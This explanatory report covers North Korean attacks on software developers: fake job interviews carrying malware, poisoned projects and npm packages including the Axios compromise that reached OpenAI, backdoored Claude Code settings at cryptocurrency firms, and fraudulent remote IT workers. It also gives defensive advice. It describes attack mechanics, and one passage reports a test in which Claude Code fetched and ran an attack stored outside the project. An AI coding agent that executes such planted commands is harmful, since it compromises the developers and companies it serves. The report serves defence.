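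The hackers behind the Contagious Interview campaign are also known as WaterPlum, Famous Chollima and PurpleBravo. In September 2026, agencies from Japan, the US, Australia and Germany published a joint advisory about them. The agencies suspect that the group belongs to a bureau of North Korea's Munitions Industry Department, according to The Hacker News' *Contagious Interview Campaign Compromises 30,000 Devices, Steals $10.71M in Crypto* (2026). If so, it is separate from the Reconnaissance General Bureau (RGB), which runs most of the country's known hacking groups. Some of the hackers also take remote jobs under false identities.

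### From the job offer to the malware

The fake recruiter usually sends the first message on LinkedIn or a freelancing site. After some friendly conversation about the role, the recruiter asks the candidate to complete a coding test or join a video interview.

For the test, the candidate downloads a project from a site such as GitHub or its competitor GitLab. Most of the code looks ordinary. The malware can start in three ways:

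- The candidate runs the program, and a hidden part of it downloads the malware.
- The candidate installs the packages that the project needs. JavaScript projects get these from npm, a huge public library to which anyone can contribute, including the hackers.
- The candidate opens the project's folder. Some code editors can run set-up tasks automatically when this happens.

Candidates who check the code before running it may still miss the malware. In 2025, more than 80% of the malicious projects on GitLab contained only a concealed loader, a small piece of code that fetches the malware from elsewhere. The most common type of loader disguised the malware's web address as a routine setting. It contacted that address, deliberately caused an error, and ran the server's reply as part of its error handling. The hackers could spread these steps over up to four files, none of which looked very suspicious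 alone. The server often sent harmless content to anyone without the right password, such as a researcher.

In the video version of the fake interview, a web page displays a fake error about the camera or the call and gives the candidate a command to fix it. The command installs malware. Koike's *OtterCandy, malware used by WaterPlum* treats this as a sister campaign called ClickFake Interview.

DomainTools' *DPRK Contagious Interview* (2026) points out that in both versions the hackers rely on professional trust rather than a flaw in the candidate's software. Real employers set coding tests too, and a candidate who wants the job has a reason to follow instructions quickly. Someone secretly looking for a new job is also unlikely to ask their current employer's security team for advice.

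The recruiter may be a real person from another country. Indicator's *I got inside a North Korean hiring scam*, a journalist's account of going through one of these interviews, describes foreign go-betweens who make the offer more convincing and may not always know who they work for.

### Why developers are worth the trouble

A programmer's computer often holds far more credentials than an ordinary office laptop. It may have tokens for downloading and changing the company's source code, keys to its cloud servers, and API keys for AI models. Programmers who maintain public packages may also have credentials to publish new versions, which a thief could use to try to spread malicious code to the packages' users.

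The malware also looks for cryptocurrency wallets, which it can empty immediately. The joint advisory warns that an infection can also give the hackers opportunities to gain access to the victim's employer, spy on it and steal its intellectual property.

One researcher's source-code token could give a hacker access to an AI developer's training code, which contains many algorithmic secrets. To a hacker who wants those secrets, the token could be worth more than a cryptocurrency wallet.

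### How many people the hackers reach

According to the advisory, the hackers infected at least 30,000 devices in more than 100 countries. *North Korean hackers infect thousands of devices across 100 countries* (Greig, 2026) reports that this figure covers December 2025 to July 2026, an average of more than 120 devices a day. The hackers took money or credentials from about 7,000 cryptocurrency wallets and stole at least $10.71 million.

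That is only about $360 per infected device, and at least three-quarters of the devices can't have yielded a wallet. By comparison, Indicator reports that North Korean hackers took nearly $300 million from the cryptocurrency company Drift after a months-long scheme in which they sent real people to a conference. The fake interviews bring in small sums from many victims, but one victim's employer may be worth much more.

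GitLab banned 131 accounts in 2025 for distributing this malware. It also found one hacker's private notes, which listed more than 1,000 potential victims. According to the notes, 209 of them replied and 88 ran the malicious project.

About 42% of the people who replied infected themselves, according to one operator's own record. Across the whole list, the rate was under 9%. At that rate, contacting 25 engineers at an AI company would give a roughly 90% chance that at least one would run the code. AI engineers might be more careful than the people on this list, and many would use a personal computer, but the hackers don't need a high success rate.

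Research published by SANS found hundreds of the North Korean hackers' malicious packages on npm in 2025, with thousands of downloads. The security company Socket found another 26 published over two days in February 2026, according to SRA's *TIGR Threat Watch*. Download figures don't measure how many people were infected, because security scanners and other automated systems download packages too.

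The hackers also produce false identities in bulk. GitLab found a North Korean team that had created at least 135 of them, using computer-altered photographs and forged passports. The team used these identities mainly to win software work, and gained access to at least 48 private codebases.

Many of the people behind the fake interviews aren't especially skilled. GitLab saw malicious projects that ran their malware twice, apparently because the operator was afraid to change someone else's code. It also found signs of several teams working in parallel with little coordination. This makes the campaign hard to stop, since blocking one team's method may leave the others unaffected.

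### UNK_DeadDrop and the projects that run when opened

In April and May 2026, hackers sent more than 250 emails to people at almost 100 organisations, mostly in the US. Naumaan and Rubio, of the security company Proofpoint, described the campaign in June and named the group UNK_DeadDrop. The recipients worked mainly in technology, education, business services and finance, including at cryptocurrency companies.

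The first emails offered programming jobs at real companies. In May the hackers began asking recipients to review open-source projects instead, and suggested that good work could lead to a job. The projects were convincing, with sensible structures, working scripts and references to real technical standards. The most recent was a toolkit for letting AI agents make payments.

Each project contained a task set to run when someone opened the project folder in a code editor. Microsoft's VS Code asked for permission first, but Cursor, an editor built around an AI assistant, ran the task without asking, so a developer's computer could be infected before the developer had read any of the code.

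The task installed an editor extension that posed as a Google service. On Macs and Linux computers, the extension restarted the malware whenever the user opened the editor. The malware also showed a fake system prompt for the computer's password, which it used to access other saved passwords. On Windows it collected passwords and wallet data, sent them off and stopped. It then deleted its files from the project, leaving less for investigators to find.

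Proofpoint thinks UNK_DeadDrop is very likely aligned with North Korea. It tracks the group separately from Contagious Interview because the two use different servers and malware, but says the new campaign may well be a more mature version of the old one. Proofpoint doesn't say how many recipients opened a project.

### How hackers used Claude Code's settings against cryptocurrency firms

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes hackers who used one employee's mistake to infect that person's colleagues. The victims were cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. Google calls the group MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE. It is also known as UNC1069, according to Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* (2026), and researchers have linked it to the poisoning of Axios, a popular JavaScript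 package.

According to *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (Cornelißen, 2026), the hackers set up fake recruiter profiles, with pictures that Google could recognise as AI-generated, and sent their targets to fake meeting pages. The pages displayed instructions to run a "diagnostic" script to fix a problem with the meeting.

The hackers then got into the companies' internal code repositories and changed a project's settings file for Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding assistant, so that it would download a backdoor when it started. Any colleague who downloaded the project and opened it in Claude Code would download the backdoor too. The hackers named their stolen or newly created GitHub tokens after Microsoft's Copilot, another AI assistant, to make them look routine.

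The attack used a Claude Code feature called hooks rather than exploiting a flaw in the assistant. Hooks are commands that run at set moments, such as the start of a session or after an edit. A team might use one to format every changed file. Because the settings are stored with the project and shared by the whole team, anyone who can change the project can also add a command to run on everyone else's computer.

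Claude Code runs a hook as an ordinary command, much as a computer starts certain programs when its owner logs in. The AI model doesn't control whether the hook runs, so training the model to refuse harmful requests wouldn't have stopped this attack.

#### Why settings need the same review as code

Most software companies require a second programmer to review a change before it becomes part of the product. Reviewers may pay little attention to settings files because these traditionally held preferences such as tab width. But some settings files can launch commands, so a malicious change to one can do as much damage as a malicious change to the code.

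Many tools besides Claude Code have files like this. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes a worm called Miasma that planted the same malware loader in seven kinds of settings file, including those of Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor and VS Code. Coker's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (2026) reports that criminals with no known link to North Korea have also hidden malicious files in the folders that AI assistants use.

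Check Point had earlier found flaws in Claude Code that let an untrusted project run commands without the user's proper consent, and Anthropic fixed them. A consent prompt gives less protection in a case like MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's, because employees have good reason to trust their own company's project. Cornelißen recommends requiring specific, named people to approve any change to an assistant's settings, and closely checking commands that download or run something.

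### Are the hackers after AI engineers?

AI appears in all of these campaigns, but mostly as bait or as a tool.

| Campaign | How AI came into it | Whom the hackers targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious projects on GitLab, 2025 | Some were aimed at AI developers | Mostly job seekers in cryptocurrency, finance and real estate; AI developers "at a low rate" |
| Fake job platform, 2025 | It advertised AI jobs, including one connected to Claude | People seeking AI jobs in the US |
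| WaterPlum, December 2025 to July 2026 | The hackers posed as AI or blockchain companies | Web designers, engineers and cryptocurrency specialists |
| UNK_DeadDrop, 2026 | Some emails offered work on AI agents | Developers in several sectors, including AI engineers who work with cryptocurrency |
| MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, 2026 | The hackers altered Claude Code's settings | Cryptocurrency organisations |

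The fake job platform is the best evidence that the hackers sought out AI workers. Validin's *Inside DPRK's Fake Job Platform Targeting U.S. AI Talent* (2025) describes it as a new variant of Contagious Interview. The site imitated Lever, a real recruitment service, and listed invented jobs, including one for a product manager working on Claude, according to a CNN report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

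The people most likely to apply for a fake job at Anthropic would work elsewhere, and some might work for another AI developer. A fake job at one AI company could therefore be a good way to break into its competitors. The use of Anthropic's name doesn't mean that the hackers broke into Anthropic or infected anyone who worked there.

None of these reports names a victim at a frontier AI developer. Some victims may never learn their computers were infected, and those who do may not want to tell their employer they were applying for another job. The public evidence shows the hackers have targeted AI workers, but it doesn't show whether they wanted AI research or just expected well-paid engineers to own cryptocurrency.

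### How developers can protect themselves

#### Separate machines for unknown code

A developer can open a stranger's project on a spare computer or a temporary virtual machine, then erase the machine afterwards. If it has no saved passwords, work tokens or wallets, there is little for malware to steal.

This protection disappears if the developer signs in to their usual GitHub account or browser profile on the spare machine. It also works only if the developer recognises the project as risky, and UNK_DeadDrop's review requests looked like normal open-source work. It would not have helped the colleagues at MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's victims either, because they had good reason to open their own company's project on their work computers.

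An employer can't supervise its engineers' private job interviews, but it could give each engineer a disposable machine for outside code and not ask what they use it for. It can also monitor work computers for code editors that launch unusual programs. GitLab's *How to detect and prevent Contagious Interview IDE attacks* (2026) describes controls that its security team built against this kind of malware. Blocking known malicious servers is less effective because the hackers quickly replace servers that hosting companies shut down, according to SentinelOne's *Contagious Interview*.

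#### Review of settings changes

Requiring a second person to approve settings changes would make MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's method much harder to use. As with device wiping, hackers who steal an administrator's account might get around the second approval. They could also hide the command well enough to fool a busy reviewer.

An attack can work even when the project itself contains nothing malicious. Udinmwen (2026), in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, reports on a test in which researchers stored their attack in an internet address record outside the project, and Claude Code fetched and ran it while trying to fix an error. Just viewing a change can also be dangerous. GitLab's *Java4Shell* mentions a flaw in another coding tool, DeepSeek-Reasonix, that let an attacker's code run when a developer viewed the differences between two versions of a file.

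Reviewing a project's settings also doesn't protect developers if the coding assistant itself is malicious. In October 2026, somebody added a backdoor to the official Claude Code extension on Cursor's marketplace, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). The attack has no known connection to North Korea. A company can reduce this risk by testing new versions of its tools before staff install them, although that also delays security fixes.

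#### Tokens that expire

Short-lived tokens help against hackers who collect credentials from thousands of machines and take time to sort through them. But on Macs and Linux, UNK_DeadDrop's malware stays on the computer, so the tokens have the same weakness against it as against the SVR's CornFlake.

Some systems issue a short-lived login token together with a long-lived "refresh" token that can obtain new ones. A malicious npm package with more than 29,000 weekly downloads stole login tokens for OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, including refresh tokens that never expire, according to Anomali's *Software supply chain attacks hit developer tools*. Nobody has publicly linked the theft to North Korea. Companies should check the lifetime of both tokens, because a short-lived login token gives little protection if the refresh token never expires.

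A token that lasts only an hour may still give a thief plenty of time. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, Adan Alvarez tested whether Claude Code could use a leaked Amazon cloud key to steal data. The write-up's title gives the time for the theft as 60 seconds. Limiting what each token can do is therefore as important as limiting how long it lasts.

The key to a cryptocurrency wallet never expires, so a developer whose computer is infected has to move the money to a new wallet before the hackers steal it. The developer should also use a clean computer to cancel and replace every password and token that was on the infected one, because the hackers could steal any replacements created on the infected computer.

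## How did a package poisoned by North Korean hackers come to run inside OpenAI?

On 31 March 2026, an automated job at OpenAI downloaded and ran open-source code that North Korean hackers had tampered with. The job helped sign OpenAI's Mac apps. The hackers had reached the job by tricking a programmer who maintained the code, without first breaking into OpenAI.

The package was Axios, a JavaScript library that programs use to exchange data with web servers. Developers get it from npm, the same public registry that carried the malicious packages in the fake coding tests. Microsoft puts Axios's downloads at more than 70 million a week, while Socket's *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm* (2026) puts them at 100 million. About 174,000 other npm packages depend on Axios, according to *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026),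 so many companies run it without having chosen it.

### How the hackers took over Axios

The hackers began targeting Axios's lead maintainer about two weeks before the attack. *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) reproduces the maintainer's account. Someone posing as a company's founder invited the maintainer to a Slack workspace with the company's branding. Its channels shared LinkedIn posts, and it had what were probably fake profiles of the company's staff and other open-source maintainers.

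The hackers then arranged a Microsoft Teams meeting, which several people seemed to attend. A message in the meeting said that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the missing item, assuming it had to do with Teams. The item was a remote access trojan, malware that lets someone else control a computer.

The maintainer used two-factor login almost everywhere, but it didn't help once the hackers controlled the computer and could take the credentials for publishing on npm.

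Axios had partly adopted a safer way to publish, in which the project's automated release process gets a temporary credential from npm. But it also kept a long-lived publishing token that worked without this process. Huntress, a security company, found that the hackers used such a token to publish directly to npm, bypassing the safer method.

### Three hours on npm

The hackers prepared a second package to carry the malware. About 18 hours before the attack, they published a harmless copy of a well-known encryption library under a similar name, so that the package would have some history. They added the malware in a new version just before midnight UTC.

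Next they published two new versions of Axios, one for each branch developers use. They left Axios's own code unchanged and added their package to the list of packages Axios needs. When a developer installed either version, npm also installed the hackers' package and ran its set-up script. The script fetched a backdoor for Mac, Windows or Linux, then replaced its own files with clean ones, so a developer who looked in the folder afterwards would have seen an ordinary encryption library.

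Socket's automated scanner flagged the malicious package about six minutes after it appeared, and 16 minutes before the first poisoned version of Axios was published. But Socket, a private company, can't remove packages from npm, and this one stayed there for more than three hours.

The hackers also slowed the response by using the maintainer's GitHub account to delete warnings from other programmers. Because the stolen account had higher permissions than a second Axios maintainer's, that maintainer couldn't shut the hackers out and had to ask npm to step in. npm removed both poisoned versions about three hours after the first one appeared.

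Huntress saw the first infection 89 seconds after that version came out. At least 135 of its customers' computers contacted the hackers' server. The worldwide total must be higher, but nobody has published a reliable count.

The malware had bugs that limited the damage. Tafani-Dereeper, of the software company Datadog, found that the Linux version crashed on the temporary machines used for many automated jobs, after sending the hackers only lists of files. The Mac version worked, but the Windows version never started its backdoor, although it was set to restart at each login.

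### Why Google and Microsoft blamed North Korea

Google attributed the attack to a group it then called UNC1069. Microsoft attributed it to Sapphire Sleet, which it says overlaps with UNC1069. The group later planted a backdoor in Claude Code settings at cryptocurrency companies.

Google linked the attack to the group mainly through the malware. *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes the backdoor as a direct successor to one the group had used before. Both versions contact their server in the same way, identify themselves with the same unusual browser name and save files in the same folders. The hackers also connected through a VPN server the group had used before.

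Microsoft connected the npm account behind the fake encryption library to Sapphire Sleet's servers. It also recognised the attack's web address as the group's and recognised the hosting company as one the group often uses.

The attribution looks fairly strong because similar code and a link to a particular npm account are different kinds of evidence, and attackers would have to fake both. However, the two companies studied the same attack, so their conclusions aren't fully independent, and Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, called the group a "suspected" North Korean actor when he spoke to The Hacker News (2026). He added that North Korean hackers have historically used supply-chain attacks to steal cryptocurrency.

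### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI disclosed its exposure on 10 April. Its *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that the job ran on GitHub Actions, a service that carries out a series of programmed steps whenever a developer needs them. One step downloaded and ran the poisoned Axios.

The job had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign ChatGPT Desktop, Atlas (its web browser) and two versions of Codex, its coding assistant. It also had access to the material OpenAI uses for notarization, in which Apple scans an app for malware and approves it. A Mac normally checks both the signature and Apple's approval before opening a downloaded app.

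OpenAI concluded that the malware probably didn't steal the certificate. It cites when the malware ran, when the job received the certificate, and the order of the job's steps. Presumably the malware ran too early or the job ended too soon, but OpenAI hasn't published the exact times, so outsiders can't check.

The malware's design makes OpenAI's conclusion more plausible. On its own, the backdoor sent only lists of files and details about the machine. It needed a command from the hackers to copy a certificate, and it checked for commands once a minute. A short signing job could have finished before the hackers realized what the machine was for. This isn't proof, because the hackers could have automated their commands. The malware's bugs probably didn't protect OpenAI, since companies normally sign Mac apps on a Mac.

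OpenAI treated the certificate as stolen anyway. It hired an outside forensics company, made a new certificate and released new versions of its apps. It also checked that nobody had altered the apps it had already published. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or compromised its systems or intellectual property.

### What a thief could have done with the certificate

With the certificate, a thief could have made the malware in a fake job interview look like the genuine Codex app.

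The certificate alone would not have let the thief change OpenAI's real apps or put a malicious update on its website. The thief would have had to get the fake app to victims another way, such as by email or through an advertisement. A signing certificate also doesn't give access to customer accounts or the servers that hold model weights. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect passwords, API keys or its apps for other operating systems.

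OpenAI also arranged for Apple to stop notarizing, or approving, new software signed with the old certificate, so Macs would block a newly signed fake unless the user deliberately overrode the warning. Before Apple stopped, a thief who had also taken the notarization material might have got malware approved, but OpenAI reviewed every approval under the old certificate and found none that it hadn't expected.

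Someone who controlled a signing job could do more harm by changing an app just before the company signed it, much as the SVR's hackers did at SolarWinds. OpenAI's check of its published apps was therefore as important as replacing the certificate.

#### Why OpenAI waited to revoke it

OpenAI did not cancel the old certificate until 8 May, more than five weeks after the attack. Cancelling it at once could have stopped people from installing genuine OpenAI apps or opening them for the first time, so the company gave users time to update. It promised to act sooner if it saw any misuse. The wait seems reasonable because new notarizations were already blocked.

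Some users still had trouble. In *Apple trashed CODEX this morning*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user complained of finding the Codex app in the bin. An Apple engineer replied with a link to OpenAI's notice about Axios. OpenAI also told companies that let only approved programs run on their Macs to update any rule that relied on the old certificate.

### The two mistakes

OpenAI blamed two errors in the configuration of a GitHub job. The first was that the job used a floating tag to identify an action, which is a ready-made step that jobs on GitHub often include. An action's publisher can move a tag to newer code, whereas a commit hash identifies one exact version, so a job that uses a hash gets the same code every time.

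OpenAI hasn't named the action. Its engineers may not have known that the job used Axios, because an action can bring in other packages without their noticing. Tafani-Dereeper gives the example of an action for sending Slack messages, which depends on Axios and which more than 23,000 public projects use. Pinning an action to a commit hash doesn't always prevent the problem, because if the action installs the newest compatible version of Axios from npm, the job can still receive a poisoned one.

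OpenAI's second error was not setting a minimum age for new packages. The minimumReleaseAge setting makes the installer ignore any version published too recently. The table shows which version of Axios an automated job would have received if it had requested the newest one in the main branch.

| Time (UTC) | On npm | Job with no delay | Job with a 24-hour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March, before 00:21 | Only genuine versions | Genuine | Genuine |
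| 31 March, 00:21 | The first poisoned version appears | Poisoned | Genuine |
| 31 March, 01:00 | A second appears, in the older branch | Poisoned | Genuine |
| 31 March, between 03:15 and 03:40 | npm removes both (accounts differ on the minute) | Genuine | Genuine |
| 1 April, 00:21 | The first would have turned 24 hours old | Genuine | Genuine |

npm removed the first poisoned version almost 21 hours before a job with a 24-hour delay would have accepted it. Even a four-hour delay would have been enough.

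#### What a delay costs

The delay also holds back urgent security fixes. A company that waits 24 hours to install new releases stays exposed to a flaw for a day after the library's developers repair it, and attackers can study the fix in the meantime to learn how the flaw works. Locking a package to one exact version can be worse because, as Microsoft points out, the package then never updates unless somebody changes the version by hand.

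A company could let someone approve an urgent fix early after inspecting it. Hackers might then present a poisoned release as an urgent fix, so the inspection has to be thorough. The delay could also vary by system. A server that faces the internet may need a fix within hours, but a job that signs apps usually doesn't, and it holds something much more valuable to a thief. Tafani-Dereeper recommends waiting a few days, but according to Datadog's own research, half of organisations use new library versions within a day of release.

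Delaying the installation of new releases works only if somebody else finds the malware in time. Scanners like Socket's can find it without anyone being infected first. But a delay would not have stopped the SolarWinds backdoor, which went unnoticed for months after its release. A signing job should therefore install as little outside code as possible, and a company can load the certificate in a separate job that installs none.

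### The TanStack attack six weeks later

OpenAI's new defences soon faced a similar attack. On 11 May, hackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a set of JavaScript tools for building websites, within six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

These hackers were probably criminals, not North Korean agents. The attack belonged to a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud, and heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that Socket suspected a group named TeamPCP. A later US government advisory from IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, also lists Mini Shai-Hulud among TeamPCP's malware. MITRE's *TeamPCP* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking groups, describes a financially motivated group that makes money through extortion and ransomware partners. Google tracks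 TeamPCP separately from the group behind the Axios attack.

The hackers got their own code into TanStack's automated release process and took a temporary publishing credential from the memory of the machine that ran it, so they didn't need a maintainer's password. Axios should have been relying on this kind of credential. It is still safer than a long-lived token, but only if outsiders can't run code in the release process.

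#### Were OpenAI's new controls in place?

The malware infected two OpenAI employees' computers. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that after the Axios attack, the company had sped up its rollout of several controls, including a minimum age for packages and software that checks where new packages come from. The rollout was happening in stages and hadn't yet reached these two computers.

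OpenAI says the settings would have blocked the download, and the timing supports this. Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* reports that an outside researcher spotted the malicious packages within 26 minutes and that npm removed them the same evening. A 24-hour delay would therefore have kept them out. The attack shows that OpenAI was too slow to protect all its machines, but it gives no direct evidence of how well the controls work where they are on.

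The criminals got further than the North Koreans had in one respect, because their malware stole a limited number of credentials from source code repositories that the two employees could reach. Some of these repositories also contained signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, and OpenAI doesn't say whether the malware copied them. The company found no misuse of the stolen credentials and no access to customer data, production systems or intellectual property.

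OpenAI again replaced its certificates, this time for Windows, iOS and Android as well as Mac, and Mac users had until 12 June to update. The certificate OpenAI cancelled because of Axios had been out of use for only three days when the TanStack attack began. Replacing a certificate does little good if employees' laptops can still reach the new one. A company can prevent that access by keeping its signing keys in hardware, as it should with its login certificate.

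### Was OpenAI a target?

The North Korean hackers chose the Axios maintainer carefully, but there is no public evidence that they chose OpenAI. They offered the same poisoned code to everyone who used the library. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* describes OpenAI as one of many organisations affected. Datadog, whose researcher analysed the malware, was another. The TanStack campaign was similarly broad. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how hackers attacked the company, which makes monitoring software, and tried to hold it to ransom.

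A broad attack can become a targeted one after the first infection. The Axios backdoor sent the hackers each machine's name, its user and the programs it was running, which would have helped them pick out interesting victims. The SVR chose its victims among SolarWinds' customers in much the same way. OpenAI has not reported any commands sent specifically to its machine or later attempts to log in to its systems, either of which would suggest that the North Koreans had picked out the company.

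## How do North Koreans get hired at Western technology companies?

Some North Koreans pose as recruiters to infect programmers' computers, and others apply for programming jobs. The applicants use false identities, work remotely and send most of their pay to the regime. They have to hide their nationality because a 2017 UN resolution requires countries to send home nearly all North Koreans earning money in their territory, and an employer that pays one may be breaking its own country's law.

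The most detailed public account comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT), through which 11 countries track how North Korea evades UN sanctions. It reported in October 2025 that the workers operate in teams, mostly in China, and that each team's manager must ensure that every worker earns at least $10,000 a month. The workers may keep as little as 5% to 10% of their earnings.

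### From the application to the wages

#### A false identity

Some workers invent a person, using an AI-generated face and forged papers, while others impersonate a real one. MSMT describes a team in the Chinese border city of Dandong whose members pasted their own portraits onto pictures of Chinese identity cards, then looked up the cards' owners on LinkedIn to imitate their careers. Workers also buy freelancing-site accounts that have already passed an identity check. One network used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs in the United States, according to a June 2025 Justice Department announcement.

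In late 2024, one North Korean worker had at least 12 identities across Europe and the United States, and used some of them to vouch for the others.

#### The interview

North Korean workers pay freelancers in South Asia and West Africa to submit as many job applications as possible or to interview in their place, according to *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms* (Greig, 2026). They also pay Americans to appear on camera, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026).

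AI makes North Korean applicants harder to recognise. Clumsy English used to be a warning sign, but workers can now use language models to write convincing profiles and messages, according to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which the US issued with allied countries in July. North Texas e-News' *Before you hire 'Dave from Plano'* (2026) cites earlier FBI warnings about applicants who used software to change their faces and voices during video interviews. The security company Nisos infiltrated a group that used AI in job interviews, according to *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026).

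Software that detects altered video will catch only some North Korean applicants, because a worker who can pay an American to appear on camera doesn't need to alter the video.

#### The laptop farm

Companies often mail a laptop to a new remote employee. A North Korean hire gives the address of an accomplice, who plugs the laptop in, connects it to the home internet and leaves it running. Investigators call such a home a laptop farm. Prosecutors say one accomplice kept about two dozen company laptops online, according to *DOJ charges 14 over a sprawling North Korean remote work scheme* (Otto, 2026).

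The worker can control the laptop from abroad with remote-desktop software, which technicians also use to fix colleagues' computers. Another option is a KVM (keyboard, video and mouse) switch, a small box that plugs into the laptop in place of a keyboard and screen. Laptop farms use switches that can be operated over the internet and need no extra software on the laptop, because the worker's typing arrives as if from an ordinary keyboard. The employer sees only an American home internet connection.

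The North Korean workers' accomplices don't always know whom they are helping. The workers look for people who are short of money, and may pose as Eastern Europeans displaced by the war in Ukraine. Paying accomplices is a significant expense. In one network that used 80 Americans' identities, six American helpers received at least $696,000, or up to 14% of the more than $5 million the scheme brought in.

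#### The wages

The employer pays the salary into an account that an accomplice controls or that the worker opened under a false name. Two of the six helpers set up shell companies with websites and bank accounts, which made the workers look like employees of real American businesses. Much of the money then went abroad.

Other intermediaries turn the wages into cryptocurrency. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the head of a Vietnamese company converted about $2.5 million for North Koreans, including IT workers' earnings, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses*. MSMT describes what seems to be the same arrangement and says IT workers had directly earned only about 15% of the money, so the sums that launderers handle are a poor measure of what the workers make.

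### How large is the scheme?

MSMT estimates that IT workers earned North Korea between $350 million and $800 million in 2024, slightly less than the year before. The Treasury Department puts the 2024 figure at nearly $800 million. Some later accounts treat the 2024 figure as regular yearly income. For example, one by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) gives an estimate of $800 million a year. The multinational alert of July 2026 contains no revenue figure.

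The MSMT's range comes from member governments that it doesn't name, so outsiders can't check it. Its other numbers suggest a total near the bottom of the range. Its country-by-country estimates for early 2025 add up to roughly 1,600 to 3,100 workers, including those inside North Korea, and it gives average earnings of $10,000 a month, or $120,000 a year:

1,600 × $120,000 ≈ $190 million

3,100 × $120,000 ≈ $370 million

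To reach $800 million, 3,100 workers would have to average more than $21,000 a month each. That is possible, because the best earn up to $100,000 a month and the MSMT calls its headcount conservative. A UN panel estimated in 2023 that as many as 10,000 workers could be overseas. But $800 million looks more like an upper limit than a best guess.

In August 2025 CrowdStrike reported 320 incidents in a year of North Koreans fraudulently obtaining remote jobs at Western companies, up 220%, according to The Washington Times (2025). That implies about 100 incidents the year before. CrowdStrike sells protection against these workers, and its count depends on how many customers it has and how hard it looks, so part of the increase may come from better detection. The same caution applies to a security company's claim that it finds one or two suspected cases a day, reported in Fox News' *North Korea’s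 fake IT worker scheme takes dangerous turn* (2026).

Warning signs linked to the scheme appeared in 11% of applications for remote US IT jobs in the third quarter of 2024 and 44% a year later, and the latest estimate is 47%. These figures come from a *Fortune* investigation, cited in a background-check company's press release that North Texas e-News published. They don't measure the share of applicants who are North Korean, because honest people can also trigger a warning sign and one worker with a dozen identities can send hundreds of applications.

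The workers are also moving into fields outside IT, such as healthcare and sales, according to The Hacker News' *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (2026).

### What the workers do once inside

Many of the North Koreans who are hired do the work. MSMT describes a team in Laos whose members spent eight years as freelance developers for one American software company. A colleague using a Ukrainian identity probably earned more than €200,000 from a European manufacturer in about a year. Another became a senior leader at an American start-up and commissioned up to $250,000 of work for it, some from other North Koreans. One member of the team, however, lost a job soon after starting because the work was late.

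Some workers now keep the job and pay freelancers in Pakistan, India or Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do it. Several people unknown to the employer may then handle its unpublished code.

#### Theft and extortion

A steady salary gives a worker a reason not to attract attention, but that reason disappears once the company discovers who they are or fires them. By then the worker may already have taken the company's code. Workers often copy it to their own GitHub profiles or personal cloud accounts, according to the *North Korea IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) by WaterISAC, a security centre for water utilities. They may also collect passwords and login cookies. Some have demanded a ransom for stolen code, and some have published it.

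Mandiant told the MSMT that extortion attempts had increased since late October 2024 and that the workers had targeted larger organisations. Recently fired workers threatened to publish their former employers' data or give it to a competitor. Previously, a fired worker was more likely to recommend another of their own false identities to the company.

Greig reports that, according to the FBI, workers have since escalated to physical threats by paying Americans to go to victim companies and intimidate people.

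An AI developer whose algorithmic secrets were stolen might be tempted to pay, but that wouldn't prove that the worker had deleted every copy.

#### Help for the hackers

Some workers share intelligence with North Korea's hackers, according to Fortune (2026). The Treasury Department says some have secretly put malware into their employers' networks. MSMT found that workers at an animation studio in the Chinese city of Dalian were in contact with known hackers and shared many accomplices with them. It is unclear how often workers hand over their logins, but a hacker who received one would start with a real employee's account on a company laptop.

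### The files taken from an AI defence contractor

One victim of the network that used 80 Americans' identities was a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. The Justice Department says the network operated from about 2021 to October 2024 and got workers into more than 100 American companies, including many in the Fortune 500. In 2023, one of the American helpers travelled to Shenyang and Dandong in China to meet the people running it.

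Between 19 January and 2 April 2024, an overseas member of the network remotely accessed the contractor's laptop and files without authorisation. The files contained technical data, and some of the stolen information was marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US rules that restrict sharing military technology with foreigners.

In October 2024 federal agents searched eight places in three states and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. On 30 June 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against nine people: six Chinese citizens, two Taiwanese citizens and a New Jersey man, whom the authorities arrested. A second New Jersey man, charged separately, agreed to plead guilty. The department alleged that the victim companies had lost at least $3 million through legal fees, network repairs and other damage.

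The announcement doesn't name the contractor or describe the technology in the files, so the files may have had nothing to do with AI models. It also gives no sign that the worker chose the company for its AI. The same network involved more than 100 employers, so the worker may have taken the job only for the salary.

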